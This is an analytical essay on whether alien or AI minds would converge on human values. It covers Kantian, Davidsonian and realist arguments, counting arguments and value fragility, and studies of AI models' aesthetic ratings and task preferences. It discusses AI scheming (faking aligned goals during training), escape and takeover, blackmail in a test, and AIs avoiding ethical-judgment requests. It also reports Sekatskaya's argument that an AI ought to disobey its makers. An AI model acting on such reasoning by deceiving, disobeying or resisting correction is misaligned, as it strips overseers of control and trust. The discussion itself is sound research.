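1. A reflective mind can step back from any desire and ask whether it is really a reason to act.
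2. It can answer only by relying on some description under which it values itself, such as being a parent or a citizen.
3. Those descriptions give it reasons only because it is the kind of being that needs reasons in order to act. Korsgaard calls this its humanity, though an alien could have it too.
4. So it must value its own humanity if it is to act at all.
5. Reasons are public, so if its own humanity gives it reasons, the humanity of others does too.
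6. So it must value the humanity of every reflective agent.

After the fourth step, in a passage quoted by Philosophy News, she concludes that "Enlightenment morality is true." Critics mostly deny the fifth premise, objecting that someone could value their own humanity without valuing anyone else's. She responds in *The origin of value and the scope of obligation*, one of the book's lectures, by drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that a private language is impossible. In her view, no reasons are essentially private either, so a reason that others can understand already has some claim on them.

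But understanding someone's reason seems different from sharing it. A chess player can understand why an opponent wants to save her queen and still take it. The cube-maker could likewise understand why humans don't want it to melt down their bicycles, and do it anyway.

The cube-maker might not satisfy the first premise either. It could compare plans by the number of cubes they produce without asking whether cubes are worth making. Korsgaard thinks that nonhuman animals similarly act on their desires without questioning them. A Kantian could say that the cube-maker is therefore not a rational agent in the full sense. The conclusion about rational agents could then still hold, but the Kantian would have to accept that a machine could be extremely capable without being one.

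Sekatskaya suggests that AIs that value their own autonomy could appreciate its value to others, which is close to Korsgaard's fifth premise. She adds that each side would expect respect in return. This expectation makes the idea more plausible among equals, but it gives a very powerful mind less reason to respect a weak one.

### Could we recognise a mind with wholly alien values?

Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, argued that the very idea of a completely alien mind makes little sense. He began with the problem of interpreting a stranger whose language we don't know. We can see what the stranger does, but many combinations of beliefs and desires would explain it. Suppose an alien will pay up to 9 tokens for a sealed box. It may think there is a 90% chance that the box holds something worth 10 tokens to it (0.9 × 10 = 9), or a 30% chance that it holds something worth 30 (0.3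 × 30 = 9). Davidson thought we could make progress only by assuming that the alien is mostly right about its surroundings and mostly wants things that we can see some point in wanting. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. His argument can be put like this:

1. A creature has beliefs and desires only if someone could in principle interpret it.
2. We can interpret a creature only by finding that it agrees with us about a great deal, including what is worth wanting.
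3. So any creature with beliefs and desires shares many of our beliefs and values.

Thomas Nagel denied the first premise, at least if the interpreters have to be people like us. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he imagined a world in which everyone permanently had the mental age of a nine-year-old. Those people could never understand some facts about the universe, though other beings might. By the same reasoning, there could be minds beyond our own understanding.

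The second premise is stronger for beliefs than for values. The cube-maker has to agree with us about where titanium is and what happens when it gets hot, or its behaviour would make no sense. But we can state its final goal in a few words even though hardly anyone shares it. We can also separate an alien's beliefs from its desires by observing more of its choices. If it will give up 5 tokens for a ticket that wins it the contents of the box when a fair coin lands heads, it probably values the contents at about 10. This method requires the alien to understand the coin toss and choose consistently, but not to want what we want.

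Davidson's argument makes it likely that we would share a great many beliefs, and probably some instrumental values, with any mind we could understand. It gives much less support to the idea that we would share terminal values. We would be no safer if he were right that a thoroughly alien system doesn't count as having a mind. Bostrom allows for a powerful system so strange that nothing in it corresponds to beliefs or desires, and such a system could still turn bicycles into cubes.

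### Moral truths and mathematical ones

Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong, good or bad, whatever anyone thinks about them. Parfit was one of the most influential. *Does Anything Matter*, a column by the philosopher Peter Singer, describes his view with a comparison. Just as we can see that 1 + 1 = 2, we can see that we have a reason to avoid agony in the future, whether or not we now care about it. We can also have reasons to prevent the agony of others. Singer came to accept a similar view, partly because of Parfit's arguments. The case for convergence then goes:

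1. Some truths about what we have reason to do don't depend on what anyone wants.
2. We discover them by reasoning, as we discover truths in mathematics.
3. A mind that reasons better than we do would discover at least as many of them.
4. A mind that sees what it has most reason to do will do it.
5. So a sufficiently intelligent mind would act morally.

Some critics deny the first premise because they don't believe in such truths. They point out that even Kant and Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, disagreed about what we ought to do. Parfit answered, according to the London Review of Books' *On What Matters*, that Kantians and utilitarians are "climbing the same mountain" by different routes. He also thought that non-religious ethics was still a very young subject. If he was right, human philosophers may eventually agree. But they all have human brains, so their agreement would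 be only modest evidence about aliens.

The comparison with mathematics has a more serious weakness. A cube-maker has a strong reason to get arithmetic right, because mistakes would waste titanium. It has no similar reason to correct a mistake about whether causing agony is wrong, unless that mistake interferes with making cubes. Minds with very different goals should therefore converge on arithmetic even if none of them cares about truth for its own sake. A moral realist has to explain why they would converge on ethics without such a practical reason, perhaps by holding that any good reasoner can see moral truths directly.

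One possible explanation is that ethical reasoning uses the same abilities as other reasoning. In 2022, the philosophers Müller and Cannon examined the standard argument that AI could destroy humanity. That argument depends on the assumptions that an AI could become intelligent enough to escape our control and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon argued that the kind of intelligence an AI would need to escape control would also let it ask whether its goals made sense. Dung cites the philosopher Peter Railton's related suggestion that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. Railton's evidence includes the cognitive problems of some psychopaths.

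These are reasons to expect a superintelligence to be good at moral reasoning, but Dung replies that it might still not care what it ought to do. Being able to reconsider a goal does not give it a motive to change the goal.

### Would it act on what it knew?

A stronger reply to Dung's point comes from moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is at least somewhat motivated to do it. If internalism is true, and there are moral truths that a superintelligence knows, it seems to follow that the superintelligence would be motivated to act morally.

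Many specialists accept moral realism and many accept internalism, but fewer accept both. In a 2020 survey cited by Dung, about 65% of philosophers who specialise in the nature of ethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both (0.65 × 0.41). The real figure is probably lower, since realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

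Internalism is also less reassuring than it seems. A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice but never be moved by it. A strict internalist would accept that such a professor could exist, but would deny that the professor's statements about what one ought to do express sincere moral judgments. The same would apply to a machine that said "killing is wrong" and went on killing. Dung concludes that this is "not comforting."

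An internalist could reply that the machine lacks some moral knowledge, so its intelligence must be incomplete. This may be right on a broad definition of intelligence, but the missing knowledge wouldn't make the machine worse at planning. Many internalists also hold weaker views, on which moral judgments motivate only people who are psychologically normal or fully rational, and other desires can outweigh that motivation. A realist can go further and accept that an agent can know a moral rule and still break it. Sekatskaya thinks this must be possible, since an agent that could not break a moral rule would deserve no praise for keeping it.

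### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Even if there are moral truths, it isn't obvious that humans know any of them, let alone that aliens would find the same ones. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, starts from the premise that natural selection influenced what people value. Almost everyone thinks they have a reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Ancestors who felt otherwise would have left fewer descendants. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might feel they ought to kill other men's children, and the mothers might not resent it. Street admits that the evolutionary details are speculative, but her argument depends only on the broad outline.

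A realist must then say whether this influence is related to the moral truth. If it isn't, Street compares the situation to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. You might land there, but only by luck. For example, if selection settled ten independent yes-or-no moral questions in a way unrelated to the truth, the chance of getting at least eight right would be 56/1,024, or about 5%.

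Careful thought doesn't obviously correct mistaken values, because people can test their values only against other values they hold. If most of those are wrong, reflection will make them more consistent but not necessarily more accurate. An intelligent lion that made its values consistent might end up with a carefully reasoned defence of infanticide.

Street thinks the realist's other explanation, that selection favoured ancestors who recognised the moral truth, is poor science. A Venus flytrap snaps shut on an insect because that response helped its ancestors. Feeling that we should return a favour similarly links a situation to a useful response, and it would have been useful whether or not we really should return favours. Her explanation is simpler because it leaves out moral truths, and she thinks it is also clearer and better explains why we have these particular values. She concludes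 that what is valuable depends on the attitudes of those who value things.

Realists have answered both parts of the dilemma. One reply is that the same argument would cast doubt on all our beliefs. Lillehammer finds an early version of this reply in an 1876 paper by Sidgwick, who saw no reason to distrust ethical beliefs in particular because of their origins. But ordinary beliefs have a defence that moral beliefs may lack. Ancestors who misjudged the edge of a cliff were likely to fall, so selection would have favoured accurate beliefs about cliffs.

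Other realists defend the claim that natural selection favored some moral beliefs because they were true. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to this claim fail. The claim is most plausible if moral truths are largely about how creatures can live together to their mutual benefit, because groups that got those truths wrong would have suffered for it. In that case, social aliens might discover some of the same truths, though not necessarily any that require protecting outsiders.

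In another reply, the philosopher David Enoch accepts that natural selection did not favour moral beliefs for being true, but denies that this makes them unreliable. He assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection pushed our ancestors towards valuing what helped them survive, so on this assumption it pushed them towards something that really is good. Critics object that he has assumed one of the beliefs in dispute. *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters* (2018) suggests an answer to objections of this kind. We can test a few of our moral beliefs against the rest, but nobody can defend all their beliefs at once without relying on any of them.

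This may be enough to let humans go on trusting their moral beliefs, but it gives much less support to the idea that other minds would share them. If we are right because selection happened to give us good starting points, a species that started elsewhere might reason just as well and reach a different morality. The same could be true of an AI whose training left it with values unlike ours. Only a realist who thinks that minds can find moral truth from almost any starting point has a general reason to expect agreement.

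### Would the truth look like human morality?

Even a mind that discovered moral truths and acted on them might not have human morals. Parfit's example about agony leaves most moral questions open. If the truth were that everyone's happiness counts equally, parents might be wrong to put their own children first, as nearly all of them do. A superintelligence that took this seriously might decide to replace humans with creatures that were easier to make happy. If Korsgaard were right, a superintelligence would respect humans as reflective agents but expect the same respect from us.

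Sekatskaya accepts this consequence. She thinks an AI would be morally obliged to disobey its makers if it found that the values they had given it conflicted with the true morality. She expects one such conflict if people insist on treating the AI as a mere tool.

Cobbe hoped that better-informed Martians would share our moral law, but better-informed minds might also condemn some of what humans do. Sidgwick's superior bee, for example, might learn that all suffering matters and stop killing drones. If it then visited a human farm where chickens spend their lives in cages, it might be as horrified as Cobbe was by the hive.

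## Does the vast number of possible minds make human-like values unlikely?

According to the counting argument, there are vastly more ways to build a mind than to build one with human values, so a mind made without special care will almost certainly have different values. Some writers argue that this lets us guess that a bee or a machine won't share our values, even if we don't know how it would reason.

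This argument owes much to Yudkowsky's *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008), which describes a map of possible minds. All humans fit into a tiny dot. Around the dot is a region of minds that may be much smarter than us but are still recognisably people, then a region of everything those people might grow into, and then all the other minds. Yudkowsky suggests that two AI designs could differ more than a human and a petunia, which at least share ATP synthase, a rotating molecular machine that has hardly changed in two billion years. One reader agreed that the space is very large but objected that sharing a component doesn't make two things similar, just as containing the word "the" doesn't make *Hamlet* resemble a restaurant menu.

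Yudkowsky considers only minds that a trillion bits or fewer can specify. A trillion bits can be set in 2^1,000,000,000,000 ways, a number with about 300 billion digits. A claim that all these minds do something has roughly that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one does it has roughly that many chances to be true. This counts against both the view that every intelligent mind must share our values and the view that no alien could. But a possible mind may be common or extremely rare, and the number of possible minds doesn't settle which.

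### Birds that count stones

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book includes a parable about the Correct-Nest aliens, intelligent birds who care a great deal that their nests contain a prime number of stones. *IABIED Book Review* (2026) explains that the birds evolved this conviction, which comes as naturally to them as disapproval of murder does to most humans.

Yudkowsky had told a similar story in *Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps*, about a species that cares above all about piling pebbles into heaps of the correct size. Its closest relatives build only heaps of two or three, and occasionally an incorrect heap of nine. The pebble-sorters conclude that "Smarter minds equal smarter heaps", much as some people expect a superintelligence to arrive at human morality.

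After the parable of the birds, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that most alien species would not want a large prime number of stones in every home. They describe this as "an easy call", like predicting that your next lottery ticket won't win. They say that most powerful AIs, if made by anything like current methods, would similarly not choose a future full of happy, free people.

The prediction about stones is surely right, but the number of alternatives alone doesn't justify it. A bird could try to keep its eggs at any of a huge number of temperatures, nearly all of which would kill them. We can still predict that alien birds will keep their eggs close to the temperature the eggs need to hatch, because birds that didn't would leave no descendants. Nothing we know of would push many species towards prime numbers in this way. Whether kindness is more like a preference for prime numbers or for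 a safe egg temperature depends on the pressures a species faces.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't really treat alien values as a random draw from all possible values. They say they would be saddened but not shocked if only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders, which implies much better odds than a random draw would give. Based on how the two kinds of mind come about, they also think such kindness is much more likely to appear in an alien society than to arise spontaneously in an AI that grew by solving artificial problems and predicting human text.

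### Picking a mind at random

To get a probability from the number of possible minds, we need to know how likely each mind is. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treats minds as software and argues that there are infinitely many of them. Infinitely many programs can't all be equally likely, because their probabilities must add up to 1. If each had the same probability above zero, the total would be more than 1, and if each had a probability of zero, the total would be 0. So we have to assume that some minds are more likely than others before we can calculate how likely human-like values are.

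*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) uses a puzzle called Bertrand's paradox to illustrate that even a simple shape can cause trouble. A triangle with three equal sides sits inside a circle, with its corners touching the circle. Someone then draws a random chord, which is a straight line joining two points on the circle. The puzzle is how likely the chord is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

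| How to pick the chord | It is longer than a side if | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Join two random points on the circle | the second point lands on the third of the circle opposite the first | 1/3 |
| Pick a random point on a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles | the point is on the inner half of the radius | 1/2 |
| Pick a random point inside the circle as the chord's midpoint | the point falls in a central circle half as wide, which has a quarter of the area | 1/4 |

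All three methods are reasonable ways to choose at random. The post concludes that "random" has no definite meaning, for minds as well as chords, until we know how the sampling works. Wilson also doesn't specify a sampling method when claiming that human morality occupies a tiny section of the possibilities.

A commenter replied that almost any method of drawing minds would yield only a tiny fraction of friendly ones unless somebody had deliberately favoured them. The poster called this "a counting argument about counting arguments" and answered with an example from biology. Of all the sets of DNA that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, nearly all might produce legless blobs of brain. Yet most real animals that intelligent have legs, because natural selection doesn't draw DNA at random. The poster added that we don't know how hard it is to set up a process that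 would make minds that spare humans as common as animals with legs.

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares counting arguments about AI to a creationist argument. There are about 10^130 possible chains of 100 amino acids, given 20 kinds of amino acid, and creationists conclude that evolution could never have found the few that work. But this ignores selection, which can preserve small improvements and build on them. The comparison is fair, but selection can only favour what makes a difference at the time. A protein that works badly can harm an animal right away, so selection can act against it. An AI whose values would lead to disaster only once it was very powerful might pass every test people gave it before then.

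### A hundred features

The answer also depends on how close a match must be. Suppose human values consisted of 100 yes-or-no features, such as whether a mind cares about strangers or gets tired of repetition, and a match required all 100. There would be 2^100 possible combinations, or about 1.3 × 10^30. If a coin toss settled each feature, the chance of a match would be 2^−100, or about 8 × 10^−31. But if some process passed on each feature with 99% reliability, the chance would be 0.99^100, or about 37%.

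| Chance that each feature matches | All 100 match | At least 90 match | At least 60 match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 × 10^−31 | 1.5 × 10^−17 | 2.8% |
| 90% | 0.003% | 58% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 37% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 99.9% | 90% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The answer changes from row to row depending on how the mind gets its features and how many of them have to match. The space of possible minds is the same size in every row.

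These figures also hold only if the features are independent, which real values probably aren't. Suppose that half of all new minds learn their values from humans and match on everything, while the other half get theirs from coin tosses. Any single feature will then match 75% of the time. Multiplying these chances across 100 features gives 0.75^100, or about 3 × 10^−13, for a complete match, but the true probability is slightly over one half. Similarly, a child growing up in Reykjavik learns thousands of Icelandic words because the people nearby speak Icelandic, however many other vocabularies are possible.

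Most defenders of counting also consider how training changes the odds. The commenter who thought the method hardly mattered gave some figures, warning that they were just the first to come to mind. On these figures, the chance that a superintelligence drawn at random would be friendly is so small that it takes thousands of zeros to write down. Starting from a network trained on human text might raise the chance to about 20%, and further training might raise it to perhaps 50%. The commenter still found counting somewhat informative, but said that "almost all the work" lies in figuring out what training does.

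Evolution on other planets would produce alien minds, but our only evidence about how it might go comes from Earth. With AI, we can run the process that produces the minds and look at the results.

### The networks that learned to add

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) criticize a version of the argument about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' goals while planning to gain power. Carlsmith had written that a schemer could have a very wide range of goals and still do well in training, whereas a non-schemer would need fairly specific ones, so in one sense there are "more" schemers. Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn arithmetic.

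Their example is a network that learned to add pairs of numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 functions, or roughly 10^430,100,828, that assign one of these sums to each pair, rightly or wrongly. The network was trained on only 992 problems. About 10^430,096,561 functions get all of those right, and almost every one of them gives nonsense on the other problems. If training had picked among them at random, the network would never have learned to add.

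Belrose and Pope cite an experiment showing that networks can represent the nonsense functions, which rules out one possible explanation for why ordinary training avoids them. Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for doing badly on a separate set of examples. These networks got nearly everything right on their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training passed close to many such networks and still ended at one that was right 98.5% of the time on new examples.

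Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should treat outcomes as equally likely when we have no reason to favour any of them. It works for dice because people make dice to be fair. Even then, it works only if we count faces. If we counted every angle at which a die could come to rest, we would expect it to balance on a corner now and then. They conclude, partly from other arguments, that the chance of scheming emerging by itself is perhaps 0.1% or less.

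Defenders answered in the comments that Belrose and Pope had counted the rules a network could learn, when they should have counted the combinations of settings that produce each rule. Training adjusts a network's settings, and a simple rule usually corresponds to many more combinations than a complicated one. In a tiny network with 20 switches, a simple rule might need only five of them in particular positions, so the other 15 could be set in any of 2^15 = 32,768 ways. A complicated rule might need all 20 in exact positions, so only one combination would produce it. If the training examples fit one simple rule and 1,000 complicated ones, the simple rule is only one of 1,001 rules, but it accounts for 32,768 of the 33,768 combinations that fit, or 97%. Counting combinations would correctly predict that the network learns the simple rule.

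This defends counting against the example of addition, but only by adding a fact about how networks learn. It also raises the question of which goals are simple. One defender thinks the simplest goal would be something like "blackness", and that a clever AI with almost any goal would give the right answers in training anyway, to avoid being found out. If so, training examples could never rule out the bad goals. This argument assumes an AI that already has a goal, knows it is being trained and can plan ahead. The same defender accepts that counting gives "negligible evidence for AI doom" if scheming of this kind isn't a realistic possibility for other reasons.

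An experiment with a video game called CoinRun provides evidence for both sides. Researchers trained a program to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran to the end and missed it, so it had learned the wrong goal. But placing the coin randomly in just a couple of percent of the training levels fixed the problem. One commenter points out that an astronomical number of crazy rules would also have fitted those levels, and the program learned none of them. Even the wrong goal it learned at first was understandable. But the program isn't clever enough to fake good behaviour, so its results are weak evidence about a mind that could.

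### Cookies, barns and *Hamlet*

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book relies on parables instead of evidence. By their count, the chapter that makes its main argument spends about 800 words on a dialogue between two aliens and over 1,400 on an imaginary AI company, but cites effectively no experiments. The book's online supplement does list worrying behaviour by real AIs, such as blackmail in a test. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail is very human behaviour, so it is poor evidence that AIs have alien drives.

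They also object to the supplement's claim that "most possible goals" that would lead an AI to play a friendly role would turn out badly if the AI pursued them to the limit. Suppose a colleague brings homemade cookies to the office. Many possible motives would explain this, and one could say that most of them aren't generous, but nobody would conclude from this that the cookies are probably poisoned.

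I think the example shows what is wrong with merely counting possibilities, but it doesn't show that AIs are safe. We trust the colleague because we know a lot about people who bake, and because the colleague has a brain like ours. But people disagree about what we should assume about an AI. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an AI that has learned to paint a barn red. It might care about red barns, or it might like smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks. Any of these preferences would lead it to paint the same barn red.

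Barnett and colleagues' objection to the book's comparison with evolution is more useful because it addresses the process that shapes a mind. Natural selection can change only the genome, which holds very little information compared with a brain and none of what an animal learns during its life. AI training adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think training is more like a person's upbringing, which has fairly predictable results. For example, a child raised where everyone thinks lending money at interest is immoral will very probably grow up to think so too.

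The reviewer of the book partly disagrees. Developers often use people's judgements to train a model of what people prefer, then use that model to train the AI. The reviewer compares the first stage to evolution, which gave us our likes and dislikes, and the second to a lifetime of learning from them. The reviewer also notes that the book doesn't seem to mention CoinRun, though it would have supported its case. Barnett and colleagues are right that a claim about current training methods should draw on experiments with them, but that doesn't make arguments without experiments worthless. A reader of their essay replied that some dangerous behaviour might not appear until AIs are much more capable.

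Yudkowsky and Soares accept that human training data makes AIs more likely to care about human concepts, but think it "doesn't help much". They compare the problem to getting the works of Shakespeare from a million monkeys at typewriters. Settling for the first act of *Hamlet* and correcting the monkeys' typing errors would improve the odds astronomically, but they would still be hopeless. Unlike language models, though, monkeys hit keys more or less at random. A model trained on *Hamlet* often enough could recite much of the first act. Reciting a speech about mercy doesn't make a model merciful, but the monkey analogy can't be used to work out how likely a model that can recite one is to become merciful.

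### One value missing

Even a mind that shared almost all human values might create a bad future. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky claims that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by goals that inherit human morals reliably and in detail. A superintelligence that shared every human value except the liking for novelty might find the best possible day and repeat it forever. One that shared every human value except conscious experience might fill the universe with machines that made brilliant discoveries without enjoying them.

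Suppose a future is scored from 0 to 1 on each of ten components of value, and it scores 1 on nine and 0 on the other. Its worth is 0.9 if worth is the average of the scores, but 0 if it is their product. Yudkowsky thinks the product is closer to the truth for at least some components. This seems right for conscious experience, since a joke that nobody can enjoy isn't worth much. It is less obvious for a sense of humour, because a world of kind, curious people who never laughed would lack something valuable but would hardly be worthless.

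Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, defines fragility as the claim that slightly different values tend to lead to importantly different places under extreme optimisation. Whether they do depends on the shape of the values. Suppose a mind divides all its resources between music and gardens, and each unit spent on music is worth 51 points to it and each unit spent on gardens 49. It will spend everything on music. A mind with the numbers reversed will spend everything on gardens, though the two minds hardly disagree. Now suppose that both get less and less from each extra unit, so that the first mind maximises:

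51 × ln(music) + 49 × ln(gardens)

Small errors in how a mind weights its values need not be disastrous, but leaving a value out can be. Suppose one mind spends 51% of its resources on music and 49% on gardens, and a second mind does the reverse. The two could share a planet happily. But a mind that gives gardens a weight of zero will make no gardens.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of an AI whose values lack only novelty to show that partly human values may not give a partly good result. They don't expect such an AI to exist, because engineers skilful enough to get everything else right would almost certainly be able to stop it from escaping before they had finished the work, as they say in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*

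Some people hope that a very small amount of concern for humans would be enough. A contributor to *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* says that humans care a little about what cows want and kill them only when it helps to achieve something else. An AI that cared about us as little as that might still leave us something if doing so took a tiny share of its resources, since even a billionth of a billion galaxies is a whole galaxy.

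Yudkowsky and Soares reply that there are many ways to care a little, and few of them would be pleasant. An AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity, or lock in the morals of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might decide that all animals count almost equally as people, and build a paradise for nematode worms. It might also edit the humans it kept, much as kind humans might edit parasites out of nature. These examples are good reasons not to rely on a vague wish for AIs to be nice, but they don't show how likely each outcome is. An AI that learned about caring from human writing would have read many warnings about careless wishes, which could make it less likely to grant them.

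Yudkowsky and Soares concede in a footnote that people would not have to put every human value into an AI one by one. People could in principle build an AI that wanted to do what humans mean, and let it work out the details. In the table, this would replace 100 features with a handful, such as who counts as human and what it means to want something. If each feature were 99% reliable, five would all match about 95% of the time. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't think current methods can realistically produce such an AI. They also consider it much more important that an AI be willing to let people correct their mistakes, and they think this willingness would be hard to maintain as AIs became more capable.

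How close the match has to be also depends on how much power the mind has. Carlsmith notes that Yudkowsky's original argument for fragility is mainly about what a superintelligence would do after taking over the world. An AI that people could still correct, or that had to bargain with others, could have some very strange tastes without ruining anything. A reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay similarly argues that human preferences overlap only partly, so a single human who became superintelligent might also be a disaster for everyone else.

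## Do AI systems trained on human data have human tastes and values?

Researchers can test existing AI systems to learn how often training produces human-like values, which the counting argument can't establish. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and many also learn from people's photographs, so they have had far more opportunity to copy us than any frog or alien.

Researchers have compared models with people on judgments of beauty, choices between tasks, and moral values. The models' answers are often close to the human average. It is harder to find out whether a model cares about the things it ranks highly, and what causes its answers to resemble people's.

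### Rating pictures

Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment*, showed 347 images to three leading models of early 2025, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. More than 500 people had already rated the same images for an earlier study. People and models both scored beauty from 1 to 9, and this line fits their average scores:

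model average = 0.97 × human average + 1.36

The models would give about 5.2 to an image that people scored at 4, and about 7.2 to one that people scored at 6. The models' scores were higher, but the gap between a plain picture and a beautiful one was nearly the same as in people's scores.

Individual people agreed with one another much less. Two people's ratings of an image differed more, on average, than a person's rating differed from a model's. A model can be closer to each person without sharing anyone's taste if its ratings fall between theirs. If Ann gives a picture 4 and Ben gives it 8, a model that gives it 6 is two points from each of them, while they are four points from each other. A model trained on text about what millions of people find beautiful can easily end up near the middle.

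The researchers also asked about emotions and bodily sensations. Beauty mostly went with the same emotions in people and models, such as joy and admiration, but it went with awe only in the models. The models' responses repeated a few emotions, such as calmness, relief and interest, while people reported a wider range.

The answers about the body differed far more. In people, beauty was linked to stronger sensations in the upper abdomen, but not to sensations in any of the other six body parts on the questionnaire. Most of the model tests showed no such link with the abdomen. In many of them, beauty was linked to weaker sensations in the hands and feet, and in one setting OpenAI's model linked it to sensations in the head.

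A model has no body, so its answers about bodily sensations can only be guesses at what a person would say. Copying human writing would explain why it guesses badly about sensations and well about other things, because people often write that a sunset is beautiful but rarely that they feel it just above the navel. Abe and colleagues also suggest that training models to behave well may have distorted their answers. The beauty scores may also be guesses, since a model that enjoyed nothing could still predict that people would like the sunset.

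### Beauty without captions

Written descriptions are not the only possible source of the match. Conwell, Hamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics*, studied networks that had learned from images alone, with no captions and no beauty ratings. Such a network might learn, for example, to recognise two altered copies of a photograph as the same picture. The researchers then tried to predict people's average ratings of 900 images from the network's internal activity, using a weighted sum:

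predicted beauty = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + … + a constant

Each f is a feature the network computes from the image, and each w is a weight the researchers fitted to human ratings. They tested the formula on images they had not used for the fitting. The best network accounted for about 75% of the variation in ratings, after allowing for the small amount of noise in the averages, and 18 networks of this kind averaged 61%. Networks also trained on captions reached up to 87%. Computer-written captions without the images accounted for 39% in the main test and 60% at best.

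So a network can pick up most of the information it needs to predict human ratings of beauty while learning to do something else. This is the best evidence here that some of the match doesn't depend on reading people's opinions, but it doesn't show that the networks like beautiful pictures. The weights used to predict ratings from a network's features came from human ratings. With the sign of every weight reversed, the same features would work equally well for a creature that loved whatever we find ugly. Similarly, people taught the chickens in Ghirlanda and colleagues' study which human faces to favour. Even these networks learned from scenes that somebody had thought worth photographing.

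Rusnak (2025), in *Representing Beauty*, found that different networks organise images more similarly when people have rated those images as beautiful than when they have rated them as ugly or middling. He compared networks by checking which pictures each one places closest to a given picture. For example, if two networks' lists of the ten closest matches for a photograph of a lake have four pictures in common, their overlap for that photograph is 40%. The overlap was higher for beautiful images even when the networks had learned from different data in different ways. One had learned with Chinese captions and another with no captions.

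Rusnak concludes that beauty has an objective basis in the physical world as well as in culture, a view close to Deutsch's idea of universal beauty. One objection is that the networks simply had similar training data. Rusnak responds by citing research in which artificial networks and human brains also organise information in similar ways.

That reply does not rule out a simpler explanation. People tend to give high ratings to photographs that are sharp, well lit and arranged around a clear subject. Such pictures may be easier for any visual system to classify, so two networks would agree about them more often than about a blurry snapshot of a cluttered desk. A sharp, well-lit close-up of a rotting fish would test this. If networks agree about the fish as much as they do about the lake, clarity rather than beauty probably explains the result. In either case, agreement about which images are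 similar does not show that the networks like any of them.

### Choosing a task and then having to do it

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models from ten companies by having them choose between two tasks and then start the one they picked. Their choices therefore had consequences for them, which ratings do not.

Models sometimes had to choose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. Half of the task types were tedious, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and half were creative, such as writing metaphors or inventing joke meanings for acronyms. Models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative tasks with the same output length. More capable models tended to show this "tedium aversion" more strongly. The correlation with capability was 0.83 among the nine models that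 always reason before answering. It was 0.58 among the nine that don't, which could be due to chance.

Models also chose which of two questions to answer, from a set of 180 questions from the website Quora and 20 that the researchers called "leisure" questions. To make the leisure questions, the researchers let models write about anything they liked, then had another model invent a question that each piece might answer. An essay on fungi, for example, became a chatty question about what makes fungi so special. Nearly every model liked the leisure questions best. Explaining concepts and troubleshooting came next. All 20 models tended to avoid requests for recommendations and ethical judgments. Among tasks from nine industries, models favoured scientific and technical jobs over real estate, retail and finance.

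To turn thousands of choices into a ranking, Wang and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every option a score on the same scale as chess ratings. If option i has the score E_i and option j has E_j, the probability that a model chooses i is:

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(E_i − E_j)/400))

Only the gap between the scores matters:

| Gap in favour of an option | Chance of choosing it |
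|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 600 | 97% |

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model picks explaining a concept over giving relationship advice 76% of the time, and relationship advice over recommending a product 91% of the time. These percentages correspond to gaps of 200 and 400 points, which puts explaining a concept 600 points above recommending a product. The model should then pick explaining a concept 97% of the time when choosing between those two. If it did so only 60% of the time, a single scale of scores would describe its choices poorly. In the actual results, the gap between a model's best-liked and least-liked types of question was usually over 600 points.

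Some models also strongly tended to pick an option because of its position, whether first or second. Llama 3.3 70B, from Meta, favoured the first of two industry tasks by 964 points, or odds of about 257 to 1. The researchers added a term to the formula to correct for this, but when a model nearly always picks the first task, its choices provide little evidence of which work it prefers.

The 20 models agreed more about question types than about industries. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two models order the items identically and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The median across pairs of models was 0.79 for question types and 0.53 for industries.

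### Would people choose the same tasks?

Wang and colleagues tested no people, so their results can't show whether these tastes are human ones. Some sound familiar, since most people would probably also rather invent a joke than alphabetize 160 words. Models strongly avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome, and many people also dislike telling a stranger that their novel is bad. Other tastes seem less familiar, since plenty of people evidently enjoy recommending products and passing moral judgment on strangers, both of which are common on websites like Quora.

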